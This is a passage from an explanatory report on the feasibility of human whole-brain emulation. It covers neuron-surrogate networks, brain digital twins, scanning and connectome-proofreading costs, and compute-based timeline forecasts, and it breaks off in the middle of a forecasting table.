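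Schulman also sees a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers first tried to write down the rules of reasoning, then turned to general methods of learning, and then some proposed copying neurons. Each time, they moved to a lower level because the one above had disappointed them, and the neuron may not be a low enough level either.

The forum essay *Is the mind a program?* offers an evolutionary explanation for why software and hardware are intertwined in the brain. A brain never has to load new software, and keeping software separate from hardware takes energy, so there was no evolutionary pressure to produce a mind that could move to another machine.

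However, emulation needs only scale separation, which lets a model ignore the finest details. The mind doesn't have to be software for this, since natural systems often have scale separation without being designed. Weather forecasters, for example, don't track individual air molecules, even though the molecules cause everything the air does. Schulman is right that a complete description of a physical system has to include its lower levels, but an emulation needs only an approximate one. He also accepts that a mind survives the constant replacement of the brain's particles, so at least some of the details don't matter.

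Schulman's argument is stronger as a warning about how much computing a copy would need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested that the project might take an extra decade or two if emulation had to work below the level of the neuron. That might be true for a level just below the neuron, but simulating a brain molecule by molecule would take far more computing than any plausible improvement in computers could supply. If the tangle Schulman describes extends down to molecules, the copy is impossible in practice.

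The fly results suggest a less extreme answer. A model with very simple neurons got most of the feeding reflex right, and at least one of its failures seems to come from leaving out a known type of molecule, which modellers could add without simulating every atom. Whether this also holds for memory and personality is still unknown.

### Noise, brain injury and drugs

Neurons don't come with a designer's exact specification, so modellers have to infer their rules from observation. Schulman asks how accurate those rules would have to be, and whether 95% or 99.9% would be enough. A computer processor that got one instruction in a thousand wrong would soon crash. In a later post for The New Atlantis, Schulman wrote that small errors in a brain model might average out as noise, but might also add up to wildly different behaviour. A commenter replied that neurons are so noisy that exact biological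 detail can't matter.

Both can be right, because the effect of an error depends on its type. Suppose a neuron has 2,000 equally strong synapses, and the model gets the strength of each one wrong by a random amount of about 20%. The errors mostly cancel, so the synapses' total strength is off by only about 20% divided by the square root of 2,000, or 0.45%. If the model instead makes every synapse 5% too strong, the errors don't cancel and the total is also 5% too high, which is about eleven times the error in the random case. The brain's own noise is mostly random, so its tolerance for noise is little evidence of how it would cope with a wrong rule.

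The same distinction applies to evidence from medicine. Some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery, which suggests that a scan with some gaps might still produce a coherent mind. But the cells that remain after an injury follow the normal rules, and they can adapt to the loss, which a frozen copy couldn't do.

A faulty emulation would be similar to a brain affected by drugs, because a drug changes the behaviour of one type of molecule wherever it occurs. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, strengthen the response to a single inhibitory transmitter and can stop people from forming new memories. Losing sleep also damages memory, partly by disrupting the production of proteins that synapses need. In all these cases, the brain's wiring is almost unchanged.

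An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might stay coherent and work well for an afternoon, yet become moodier or more forgetful over the following months. It could also drift into a state that no living brain reaches, which medical evidence doesn't cover. An operator could limit the drift by restarting the copy from its original scan every morning, but it would lose everything it had learned the day before.

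## Can a coarser copy avoid the slowness?

Much of an emulation's computing simulates details that may not affect behaviour, such as how current spreads along a dendrite or how a synapse refills its store of transmitter. A trained neural network might produce the same signals without simulating those steps. Engineers could use such networks to replace single neurons, a brain region they have recorded, or a whole emulation once they have one. In general, the more of the brain a network replaces, the more computing it saves and the harder it is to predict what the copy will do in a new situation.

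### A network in place of each neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London published the best-known attempt on a single neuron in 2021. They fed many patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed simulation of a rat's pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, and trained an artificial network to predict the cell's voltage and spikes from the same input. The best match had seven hidden layers of 128 units each, according to *Functional Connectome* (2022), a paper on imitating brain circuits. When the simulated cell had no NMDA receptors, a single layer of 128 units was enough. These receptors sit at excitatory synapses and pass far more current when several nearby inputs arrive together, so a dendritic branch does more than add up its inputs.

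The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, although four layers perform almost as well as seven. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating one neuron takes about 18 billion FLOP/s.

Later designs need much less computation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a network organised more like a real cell. One version, which first sums the inputs on each of its virtual branches, accurately predicts the detailed model's output with only 8,104 parameters. The table compares both networks with the simulated neurons of the 2025 estimates, using the same two operations per parameter.

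| What the computer runs for each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments, synapses updated at every step | 160 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Five compartments, event-driven synapses | 3.7 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network | 18 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

So a trained network needs no less computation than an efficient simulation of fairly simple neurons. But if a copy needs fully detailed neurons, for which Sandberg and Bostrom's figures imply 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, the smaller network would cut the computation by a factor of roughly 70 to 700.

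Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, also trained networks to stand in for detailed models of neurons. Their network reproduced coincidence detection, in which two weak inputs trigger a spike only if they arrive close together. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, thought such networks could make it possible to simulate large circuits efficiently. For a whole brain, though, they would reduce only the arithmetic, and chips would still have to exchange as many spikes as before.

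A network can score highly on accuracy and still produce many false spikes. A version of the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron scored about 0.992 on a standard measure. This means that, given one millisecond in which the detailed model spiked and one in which it didn't, the network gave the first a higher probability of containing a spike about 99.2% of the time. But a cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000. If the network predicted spikes in 1% of those, it would add about ten false spikes a second.

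Human neurons are also harder to imitate. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested predicted a human neuron less accurately than the matching rat neuron. The human neuron has a larger dendritic tree, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply.

A survey, *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026), warns that these networks can't cope with input unlike their training data, and that the time spent training them can cancel the time they save. Both problems would be worse in an emulation. Every neuron has its own shape, and if training a network for each one took an hour on one GPU, 100,000 GPUs would need almost a century to get through a human brain. Engineers would have to train one network per cell type, or a general one that takes a cell's shape as an input, and accept some loss of individuality. Learning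 would also keep changing synapse strengths, which could push a cell outside the range its network had been trained on. And because the training data come from a simulated neuron, the network will copy the simulation's errors.

### A network trained on a mouse's visual cortex

A bolder approach is to leave out the neurons' machinery and wiring, and train a network directly on recorded brain activity. Neuroscientists call the result a digital twin if they fit it to one brain and use it to predict that brain's responses.

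The leading example is a model of the mouse visual cortex that Wang and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes how they trained it on large recordings of brain activity from mice watching film clips. Given a film, the network predicts how active each recorded neuron will be, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded activity.

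The model has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to estimate where on the screen it was looking. Another takes in the animal's running and the width of its pupils, which affect how strongly the visual cortex responds. A large shared core turns the video into visual features, and a final stage uses those features to predict each neuron's activity.

Most of what the core learns about vision is common to all the mice, so Wang's team could reuse it for a new animal and fit only the parts specific to that animal. The Ticker reports that four minutes of recording were enough. The model could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new films and to types of image that were not in its training data. Andreas Tolias, the study's senior author, called this sort of generalisation "the holy grail".

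The model also predicted the type and location of individual neurons, which the team checked against the cubic-millimetre wiring map of mouse visual cortex. This suggests that recordings of activity contain some information about the underlying anatomy, so a copy trained on them might get some unrecorded details right.

Slowness is hardly an issue here, since the program doesn't simulate any synapses. But it predicts only what these visual neurons will do in the moments after the mouse sees something, not what the mouse will do next or what it will remember tomorrow. Extending the model to the rest of the brain would take more than a bigger network, because an experimenter knows exactly what is on the screen, whereas most of the brain's input comes from other parts of the brain.

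### The human projects of 2026

The human projects rely on scanners outside the head. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons indirectly.

Meta's TRIBE v2 was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people, according to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images*. It takes in video, sound and text and predicts the signal in 70,000 small blocks of the brain. If all 86 billion neurons were divided equally among those blocks, each block's signal would average over about 1.2 million neurons. On its best dataset, the model's prediction matched the group's average response twice as closely as the typical individual's scan did.

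That is useful for a researcher who wants to know how brains generally respond to a film. It is nearly the opposite of what someone who wants to copy a person needs, because a person's scans differ from the average partly through noise and partly because that person is different from others. TRIBE v2 has a layer specific to each person, and a little extra training on someone's scans improves its predictions for them. Still, Meta's researchers told IBM's *The brain in the machine* that any prediction for a new person or stimulus needs an experiment to confirm it.

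Stanford University announced a larger effort on 2 November 2026. Its Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding it, and Stanford declined to disclose the amount. The project will combine high-field fMRI, which can locate activity to about a millimetre but is slow, with a wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond but locates them poorly. Chan reported on 11 November, in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026), that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

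The work will proceed in ten campaigns, each covering a different set of mental abilities. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer questions about what they remember and describe what they experienced. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) promises to test its models on conditions kept out of the training data and on other laboratories' data, and to compare them with simpler models. The team also hopes that a model forced to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the skull.

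The Transmitter noted doubts about whether the project was feasible or scientifically useful. The wider dispute is over whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Brunton, whose team got a virtual fly to walk with a worm's connectome, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault debate both questions in a published exchange described in The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The dispute has practical consequences for emulation. Stanford's researchers want to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy, and passive recordings may not be enough to show them. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) makes the related criticism that recent whole-brain models can reproduce an individual's activity but mostly describe it.

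### Measurement as the limit

A review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick, "Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", identifies data as the main obstacle. It proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale" that ranks models by how finely researchers can measure a brain, how much of it they can cover and how often they can repeat the measurement, rather than by the number of simulated neurons. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* explains that a practical digital twin of a human brain would combine electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the person's whole brain.

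By this standard, even Fudan's 2024 run is only a partial counterpart of a brain, according to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* in The Brighter Side of News. The requirement to keep updating is also hard to meet. The article cites a 2025 survey of human digital twins across medicine, in which only 18 of 149 studies had models that were personal, regularly updated and able to predict.

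A rough calculation supports Zhang's view. Stanford's plan amounts to 140 hours of scanning per person. If we generously assume that all of it is fMRI and that the scanner measures a million separate points every second, the scans would produce 5 × 10¹¹ numbers per person, or one for every 340 synapses. Neighbouring points and successive seconds largely repeat each other, so the scans would contain much less useful information than that, and more computing can't make up the difference.

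Knowledge from other brains can fill part of the gap, which is why the Stanford hypothesis isn't absurd. If all human visual cortices follow similar rules, a model can learn those rules from a hundred people and apply them to the next. But this only supplies what people have in common, so someone's memory of a particular conversation still has to come from measurements of that person.

In the largest set of personal models so far, the detail specific to each person is still coarse. In November 2026 an international team reported models of 6,986 people, each dividing the brain into 90 regions of about a billion neurons each. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that personalising the models improved their match to recorded activity by an average of 12% in a test with 2,018 of the participants. The models' settings for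 how easily each region becomes active also tended to follow the amount of grey matter there, which the team had not used to fit the models. The average correlation was 0.27, which means grey matter accounted for about 7% of the variation in those settings. The models capture real differences between people, but nothing as specific as a belief or a skill.

### From a few seconds to several months

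Good predictions over a few seconds are weak evidence that memory and judgement will hold up for months. A simple case shows why. Suppose a person's choice depends on two motives, x and y, with weights a and b:

tendency to act = a·x + b·y

If x and y have been equal in every observation, the record determines only the sum of their weights, a + b. Weights of 3 and 1 fit the whole record as well as weights of 1 and 3. But if x later appears without y, the first version's tendency to act will be three times as strong as the second's.

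For example, an accountant's honesty may always have helped her career. A copy that values honesty and a copy that values promotion might then fit her emails, her work and even her brain scans equally well. More data of the same sort won't show which copy is accurate. Someone has to observe her when honesty and promotion conflict, or examine whatever in her brain makes the difference. Many motives coincide like this in an ordinary life, and a copy used for months at new work will face situations where some of them conflict.

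Memories raise a similar difficulty. A recording can reveal a memory only if something brings it to mind during the recording, and 140 hours in a scanner will prompt very few of a person's memories. The rest may be intact in the synapses but leave no usable trace in the data. A scan of the wiring at least captures the synapses that store those memories, even if nobody can yet read how strong those synapses are.

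Zhang would deal with drift by keeping the twin connected to its original. In a closed loop, the twin makes a prediction, researchers compare it with the living brain, and they use the difference to correct the twin. A 2025 model of macaque brains already updates itself in real time from electrodes on the brain's surface, and it can distinguish an awake animal from an anaesthetised one. This seems the right approach for medicine, but a route to human-level AI that relied on it would need the original alive and in the laboratory. A twin that ran at five times human speed would also outpace its corrections, because the living brain supplies only one day of experience per day.

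### Distilling a finished emulation

If somebody built a faithful emulation, it would be a much better source of training data than any scanner. Machine-learning engineers often train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, which they call distillation. An emulation could serve as the large network. Its operators could put it in any situation, including the conflict between honesty and promotion, and record every simulated neuron. They could then reset it to the same starting point and change one thing at a time.

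The nearest existing work is on a tiny scale. *Functional Connectome* describes training an artificial network to imitate other artificial networks that have some biological features, and then to imitate a more realistic model of circuits in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

Distillation would turn a high running cost into a one-off expense. Under the 2026 projection, an hour of thought by a fast emulation costs $8,000, so 10,000 hours of training examples would cost $80 million. If the small network then did ten million hours of work, the training examples would add $8 to the cost of each hour. Nobody knows whether 10,000 hours of examples would be anywhere near enough.

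A slow emulation could supply short examples too. At a slowdown factor of 120, a thousand hours of experience would take one machine nearly 14 years, but 100 machines could each run a different set of situations and finish in 50 days.

Distillation doesn't work for slow changes in the mind. To learn how a person's views and skills develop over a year, the small network needs examples in which the emulation lives through a year, and each day depends on the one before. If the emulation runs 120 times slower than a human, that takes 120 years however many machines there are. At five times human speed, it takes about ten weeks. Distillation can therefore reduce the computation an emulation needs, but the copy will capture long-term learning only if the original emulation already ran at a tolerable speed. Distillation also doesn't make the first emulation arrive any sooner.

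### Would ordinary AI get the pieces first?

Nick Bostrom raised a different worry about partial copies in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A push for emulation might first produce what Bostrom called neuromorphic AI, a system that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Bostrom called the two coupled technologies because progress on one tends to bring about the other.

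Some parts of the brain are much easier to record and model than others, so researchers will probably understand many pieces well before they can emulate a complete person. An AI company can use any single piece that improves its product and discard the biological detail that doesn't help, whereas an emulation needs every essential piece to match the original. If emulation researchers fill gaps in their model by training it to perform well, they produce something even closer to ordinary AI, because training a system to be capable is easier than training it to be capable in one person's way.

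*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum discussion, makes the same point about how much computing emulation needs. Once emulation researchers discover how a circuit works, AI developers can use an idealised version that leaves out the biological detail and runs far faster. People therefore have a reason to abandon emulation partway, because it is slow. Maximilian Schons, writing in Asimov Press, presents much the same transfer as a benefit. He describes emulations as a tool for finding nature's computational solutions and using them elsewhere.

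One small example is the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, which began as an imitation of a cortical cell. The paper that introduced it also used it for machine-learning tasks that require a long memory.

The history of AI offers mixed support. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified versions of real ones. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, owe part of their design to recordings from the visual cortex of cats. But the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017 and took little from neuroscience. Most gains since then have come from more data, more computing power and better training. In TRIBE v2, AI helps neuroscience instead, since three ordinary AI models process the film, sound and text before the program predicts anything about a brain.

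There is no obvious way to put a connectome into a language model. The rules by which synapses change would be far more valuable to an AI company, especially if they explained how people learn from so few examples. Those rules are also among the largest gaps in current brain models. Bostrom's coupling is therefore weak for scanning and strong for research on those rules, and a complete emulation needs both.

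The forum discussion goes further and predicts that even a finished emulation would soon be edited until it was no longer a copy of anyone. An employer who could edit it would remove distractions, add direct links to other software and keep whichever changes raised output. This seems likely where the employer only wants the work done, but much less likely where a customer is paying for one particular person, because every edit would make the emulation less like that person.

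## How long would it take to scan and map a human brain?

A trained network can learn from recordings what brains have in common, but a faithful copy of one person needs a map of that person's synapses. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring 10 nanometres on each side. A microscope recording 200 million voxels a second would need about 190,000 years to scan the whole brain.

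Many microscopes would scan the brain in parallel. How long the project takes depends on how many microscopes someone can buy, how much human labour it takes to correct the neuron-tracing software's mistakes, and how many steps have to be done in sequence.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

Seeing individual synapses requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. The finest MRI scans of a living brain divide it into blocks about 100 micrometres across, each big enough to hold a trillion of the voxels above. Light microscopes can resolve details of about a micrometre in living tissue, but only to a depth of around a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. So laboratories have to preserve the brain and take it apart.

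Most of them use electron microscopes on slices about 30 nanometres thick. These microscopes resolve more detail than necessary but image only a thin layer at a time, and a human brain would yield 30 to 40 million slices. Some instruments instead photograph the face of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and photograph the new face.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers grow a polymer gel through it, attach the tissue's molecules to the gel and add water, which makes the gel swell to between 16 and 24 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can then resolve details that were too small before. The best published method, LICONN, has a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. That is coarser than the 5 nanometres that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop asked for, but Zanichelli and colleagues judge it good enough to trace all the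 neurons in a piece of mouse cortex. LICONN also keeps the proteins in place, so coloured antibodies can show which receptors are at a synapse.

The tissue swells in all three dimensions, so a whole human brain would become 5 to 17 cubic metres of gel. A laboratory would have to cut the brain into slabs first and match up the cut fibres afterwards.

### Counting microscope-years

If 20 fast multi-beam electron microscopes took four years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, the scan would take 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so imaging it at the same rate would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

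This assumes that each machine records 200 million voxels a second continuously. Current machines sustain between 100 and 200 million, so the true figure could be twice as high. Some researchers have proposed factories with hundreds of electron microscopes. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, a 2025 review, estimates that these would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. A factory with 500 microscopes would need 380 years to scan one human brain. In 2024, Viren Jain of Google told BetaNews that mapping a human brain with the technology available then might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years.

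Expansion microscopy is even slower with a standard laboratory microscope. LICONN's developers used one to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, one microscope would take nearly 900,000 years to image a human brain. A newer microscope called ExA-SPIM, which lights up a whole plane of tissue at once, records voxels 56 times faster. At that speed, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years.

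| Method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscopy | 80 | 190,000 | Works on about a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion, standard microscope | 370 | 900,000 | Works on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Expansion, faster optics | 7 | 16,000 | Each half works separately |

The last row is a projection. ExA-SPIM reaches its speed at a resolution too coarse for tracing every axon, and nobody has shown that it is as fast on tissue prepared using LICONN's method. The LICONN sample was also about a billion times smaller than a human brain. A single tear or badly stained patch that may not matter in a small sample of cortex could interrupt the tracing of millions of axons in a whole brain.

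The figure of 16,000 microscope-years also covers only one pass over the tissue. One pass can show four to six kinds of protein, and researchers have to wash and restain the sample to see more. If a model needed 18 proteins at full resolution, scanning would take three to five passes, or 48,000 to 80,000 microscope-years.

Even so, the faster optics would greatly reduce the cost. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion and could image a human brain in a year. Imaging one with electron microscopes would cost $480 billion to $720 billion, based on 2,400 times the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse brain.

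### Tracing and proofreading

The images are useful only after software has traced each neuron through them. Google and the Janelia Research Campus did this for their 2026 connectome of a male fruit fly. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, one AI model filled in the tissue missing between separately imaged blocks, and another moved through the volume outlining each neuron. Other models found the synapses.

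*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that tracing software makes. A split error leaves one neuron in separate pieces, and a merge error joins two neurons into one. People then correct these errors by hand, which connectome researchers call proofreading. Merge errors are harder to fix than split errors, so Janelia's proofreaders sometimes asked Google for a version of the software that joined fewer pieces.

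Proofreading maps of fly brains has become much faster. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020) reports more than 50 person-years of proofreading for about 25,000 neurons. The 2026 map of the male fruit fly brain took 44 person-years for 166,700 neurons, according to the team's paper in Cell, as reported in RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many neurons per person-year. Further savings look likely, since *Autoproof* (2025) found that a model trained on past corrections could deliver about 90% of the useful merges in one proofreading task with a fifth of the human effort.

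Mammalian brains are harder to map because their neurons are larger and branch more. Proofreading one neuron from mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. In the MICrONS dataset, which covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, people have proofread only about 2% of the neurons. The share is smaller in the equivalent human dataset, where Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons out of about 16,000.

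At 40 hours each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million person-years. *Scaling up connectomics*, Wellcome's 2023 report on what a mouse connectome would require, estimates about 100,000 person-years, or about three hours per neuron. The gap probably comes from how complete a map each estimate assumes. Nobody tries to fix every error, and a project that stops once it has most of a neuron's synapses can skip many of the thin, distant branches that take the longest. That may be acceptable for a reference map of the mouse, but a copy of a person would be missing a set of connections for each branch skipped.

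### How far PATHFINDER gets

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is the largest advance in proofreading so far. It cuts the image into fragments of neurons, tries different ways of joining them, and uses a second neural network to check whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. In a test on all the axons in a small volume of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods. Its developers calculated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

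Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, divide 300,000 person-years by that factor of 84, which leaves about 3,600. They give 300,000 as Wellcome's lower estimate, but the figure in Wellcome's own summary is 100,000, which would leave about 1,200. They then trained PATHFINDER's shape-judging network partly on millions of artificial neuron fragments. This removed another 4.4% of the errors, which they estimate would save 157 person-years.

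The improved version still makes about 0.76 errors per millimetre of axon, or about 38 in an axon whose branches add up to 50 millimetres. The 84-fold gain is also extrapolated from short stretches of axon in one small, well-preserved sample. In a whole brain, the software would have to follow axons for centimetres, across the joins between slabs.

Maximilian Schons writes in an essay for Asimov Press that PATHFINDER can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years of full-time work. This is so close to the 3,600 person-years above that the hourly rate almost certainly describes a person working with PATHFINDER's output, not the software working alone. A human brain would then take about nine million person-years. Even if the full 84-fold gain holds up, proofreading would have to become about a thousand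 times faster still for a team of 2,000 to finish one human brain in less than five years.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart before imaging them. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes PRISM, a method developed by the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio. Researchers use genetic techniques to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 marker proteins. The proteins spread along the cell's branches, and after the tissue is expanded they appear as colours under the microscope. If two fragments on either side of a gap have the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

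Eighteen markers, each present or absent, allow 262,144 (2¹⁸) combinations. About 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each combination, but sharing matters only when the neurons are close together. If a broken axon has a thousand possible continuations nearby, and all combinations are equally common, the chance that at least one wrong continuation matches by accident is about 0.4%. A human brain has many more neurons but not many more possible continuations near each break, so barcodes should scale to larger brains better than human proofreading does.

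Barcoding is harder in people because only living cells can make the barcode proteins. Researchers can breed or treat mice to make them, but a person would need gene therapy that reached nearly every neuron some time before death, and no such therapy exists. Barcodes might therefore greatly improve connectome mapping in mice but help little in humans, unless AI trained on barcoded mice becomes good enough to trace human neurons without barcodes.

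Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes Connectome-seq, a related method that doesn't use imaging. It tags each neuron with its own RNA sequence and uses proteins to carry the tags to the synapses. Researchers then extract the synapses and sequence the RNA. Two tags found together mean that their neurons were connected. Researchers have mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse this way. Sequencing is fast and cheap, but extracting the synapses presumably loses the shape of the cells and the position of each synapse on the dendrite, both of which detailed neuron models need. The method also requires living cells to make the tags.

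### $22 billion or $100 million for a mouse?

In 2023, Wellcome expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years and proofreading alone to cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. The table reduces Wellcome's estimates by the savings that the developers of these methods claim. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs tenfold and better software to make segmentation (dividing the images into cells) 10 to 100 times cheaper. The proofreading row divides Wellcome's estimate by 84, the factor claimed for PATHFINDER.

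| Step | Wellcome, 2023 | With the claimed savings |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $110–360 million |

So $100 million is slightly below the project's cost if every saving reached its best case. Barcodes, which the table leaves out, might make proofreading cheaper still. But PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscope images and the cheap imaging comes from expansion microscopy, so adding the two savings together assumes that the software traces expanded tissue equally well.

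Wellcome's estimate of billions of dollars looks out of date, because most of that money was for proofreading by hand and there is a good case that proofreading can be done much faster. The $100 million figure is better read as a target. It works out at $1.43 a neuron, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent zebrafish work cost about $100 a neuron, down from $16,500 for the original worm.

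Scaling the $100 million cost of a mouse connectome by brain volume gives $240 billion for a human one. Payne suggests that later mouse connectomes could cost as little as $10 million each once the equipment exists, which would reduce the human estimate to $24 billion.

### Mouse projects in late 2026

There is still no connectome of a whole mouse brain. The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fly's brain, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It took a team of 50 about four years to make, with seven electron microscopes running for more than a year. A mouse brain is around 6,500 times the size of a fly's, so imaging one with the same microscopes would take over 45,000 microscope-years. The estimate of 80 microscope-years relies on much faster machines, which nobody has yet run on a whole mouse brain.

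MICrONS took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. Its American successor, BRAIN CONNECTS, is developing methods for the whole mouse brain, which is about 500 times larger than the volume MICrONS mapped. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* expects that to take many years. Current efforts aim to map volumes of about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the mouse brain. Google is also working on a section of mouse brain, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge has a programme meant to start with smaller vertebrates and work up to the mouse.

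Funding is arriving in fairly small amounts. In October 2026, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* described Davi Bock's plan to make this kind of imaging available to other biologists. Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for an earlier fly connectome. His plan is useful, but it isn't a project to map a mouse brain.

Wellcome's goal of 10 to 15 years would mean a mouse connectome between 2033 and 2038. Payne's five-year target expires at the end of 2029, and to meet it, E11 would have to increase the volume it can map about tenfold every year. Januszewski and Rieger, who build the tracing software, wrote in April 2026 that whole mammal brains remained "far out of reach". Wellcome's range seems safer unless somebody funds a mouse project on the scale Schons describes.

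### What better AI can speed up

Tracing and proofreading are the obvious candidates because they happen entirely on computers, and every correction a person makes can help train the next version. Gerry Rubin of Janelia told International Business Times that he hopes a mouse will need no more people than the fly did, although a mouse brain has a thousand times as many neurons. Fifty people working for five years is 250 person-years, so PATHFINDER would have to improve by another factor of 5 to 14, which seems quite achievable given the progress since 2023. A human brain would require a much more demanding improvement, by a factor of a thousand or more, but no law of physics rules it out.

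AI can also save some imaging time. A microscope might scan quickly, then rescan only the places where the software's results are uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human scan to produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), and AI methods have compressed such images by a factor of up to 128. But Payne points out that storing the raw images of even one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so software will have to discard most of the data as the microscopes produce it. If researchers later needed a discarded detail, they could not rescan the tissue, because it would be gone.

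The laboratory work is harder to speed up. Preserving, staining and expanding tissue depend on chemicals soaking in and reacting, so better software would not shorten the several weeks of preparation. A one-year scan with the faster optics would need 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers or robots, and a one-month scan would need 12 times as many of each. A very capable AI might design better microscopes, but it would still have to get petabytes of information out of the tissue, and nobody knows how to do that with a living brain.

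Trial runs take time too, because each one depends on the result of the last. A team would want to scan at least one whole mouse brain, build the emulation and compare it with the animal's recorded behaviour before risking a human brain. If each attempt took two months, three failures would add six months. To check whether the emulation keeps learning normally over months, the team would first have to watch a living mouse for that long, and a careful team might then repeat the whole process with monkeys. This caution is justified because scanning destroys the brain, so a scan that missed an important protein or tore the tissue in the wrong place could not be repeated on the same person.

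## When was emulation expected, and how does that compare with other AI?

Most forecasts of emulation start from the price of computers. The forecaster decides how much computing a copy needs, picks a budget, extends the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and reads off the year when the budget is enough. As a formula:

year = Y + D × log₁₀(C / (B × P))

C is the speed the copy needs in FLOP/s, B is the budget in dollars, P is the speed that one dollar bought in year Y, and D is the number of years that speed takes to rise tenfold. The result is the earliest year somebody could buy the hardware to run a copy in real time. An emulation also needs a scan and a working model of neurons, and no price trend covers those.

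### The roadmap's dates

Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends in computing power per dollar. In the slower trend, for ordinary computers, a dollar bought about 2.3 million FLOP/s in 2007, and that figure rose tenfold every 6.4 years. In the faster trend, for supercomputers, a dollar bought about 10 million FLOP/s in 2008, and that figure rose tenfold every 3.7 years. They estimated that emulating a network of spiking neurons needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. For $1 million to buy that much, computing power per dollar has to rise 430,000-fold from its 2007 level, which takes about 36 years on the slower trend and gives a date of 2042.

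| Level of detail | Slower trend | Faster trend, as printed | Faster trend, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
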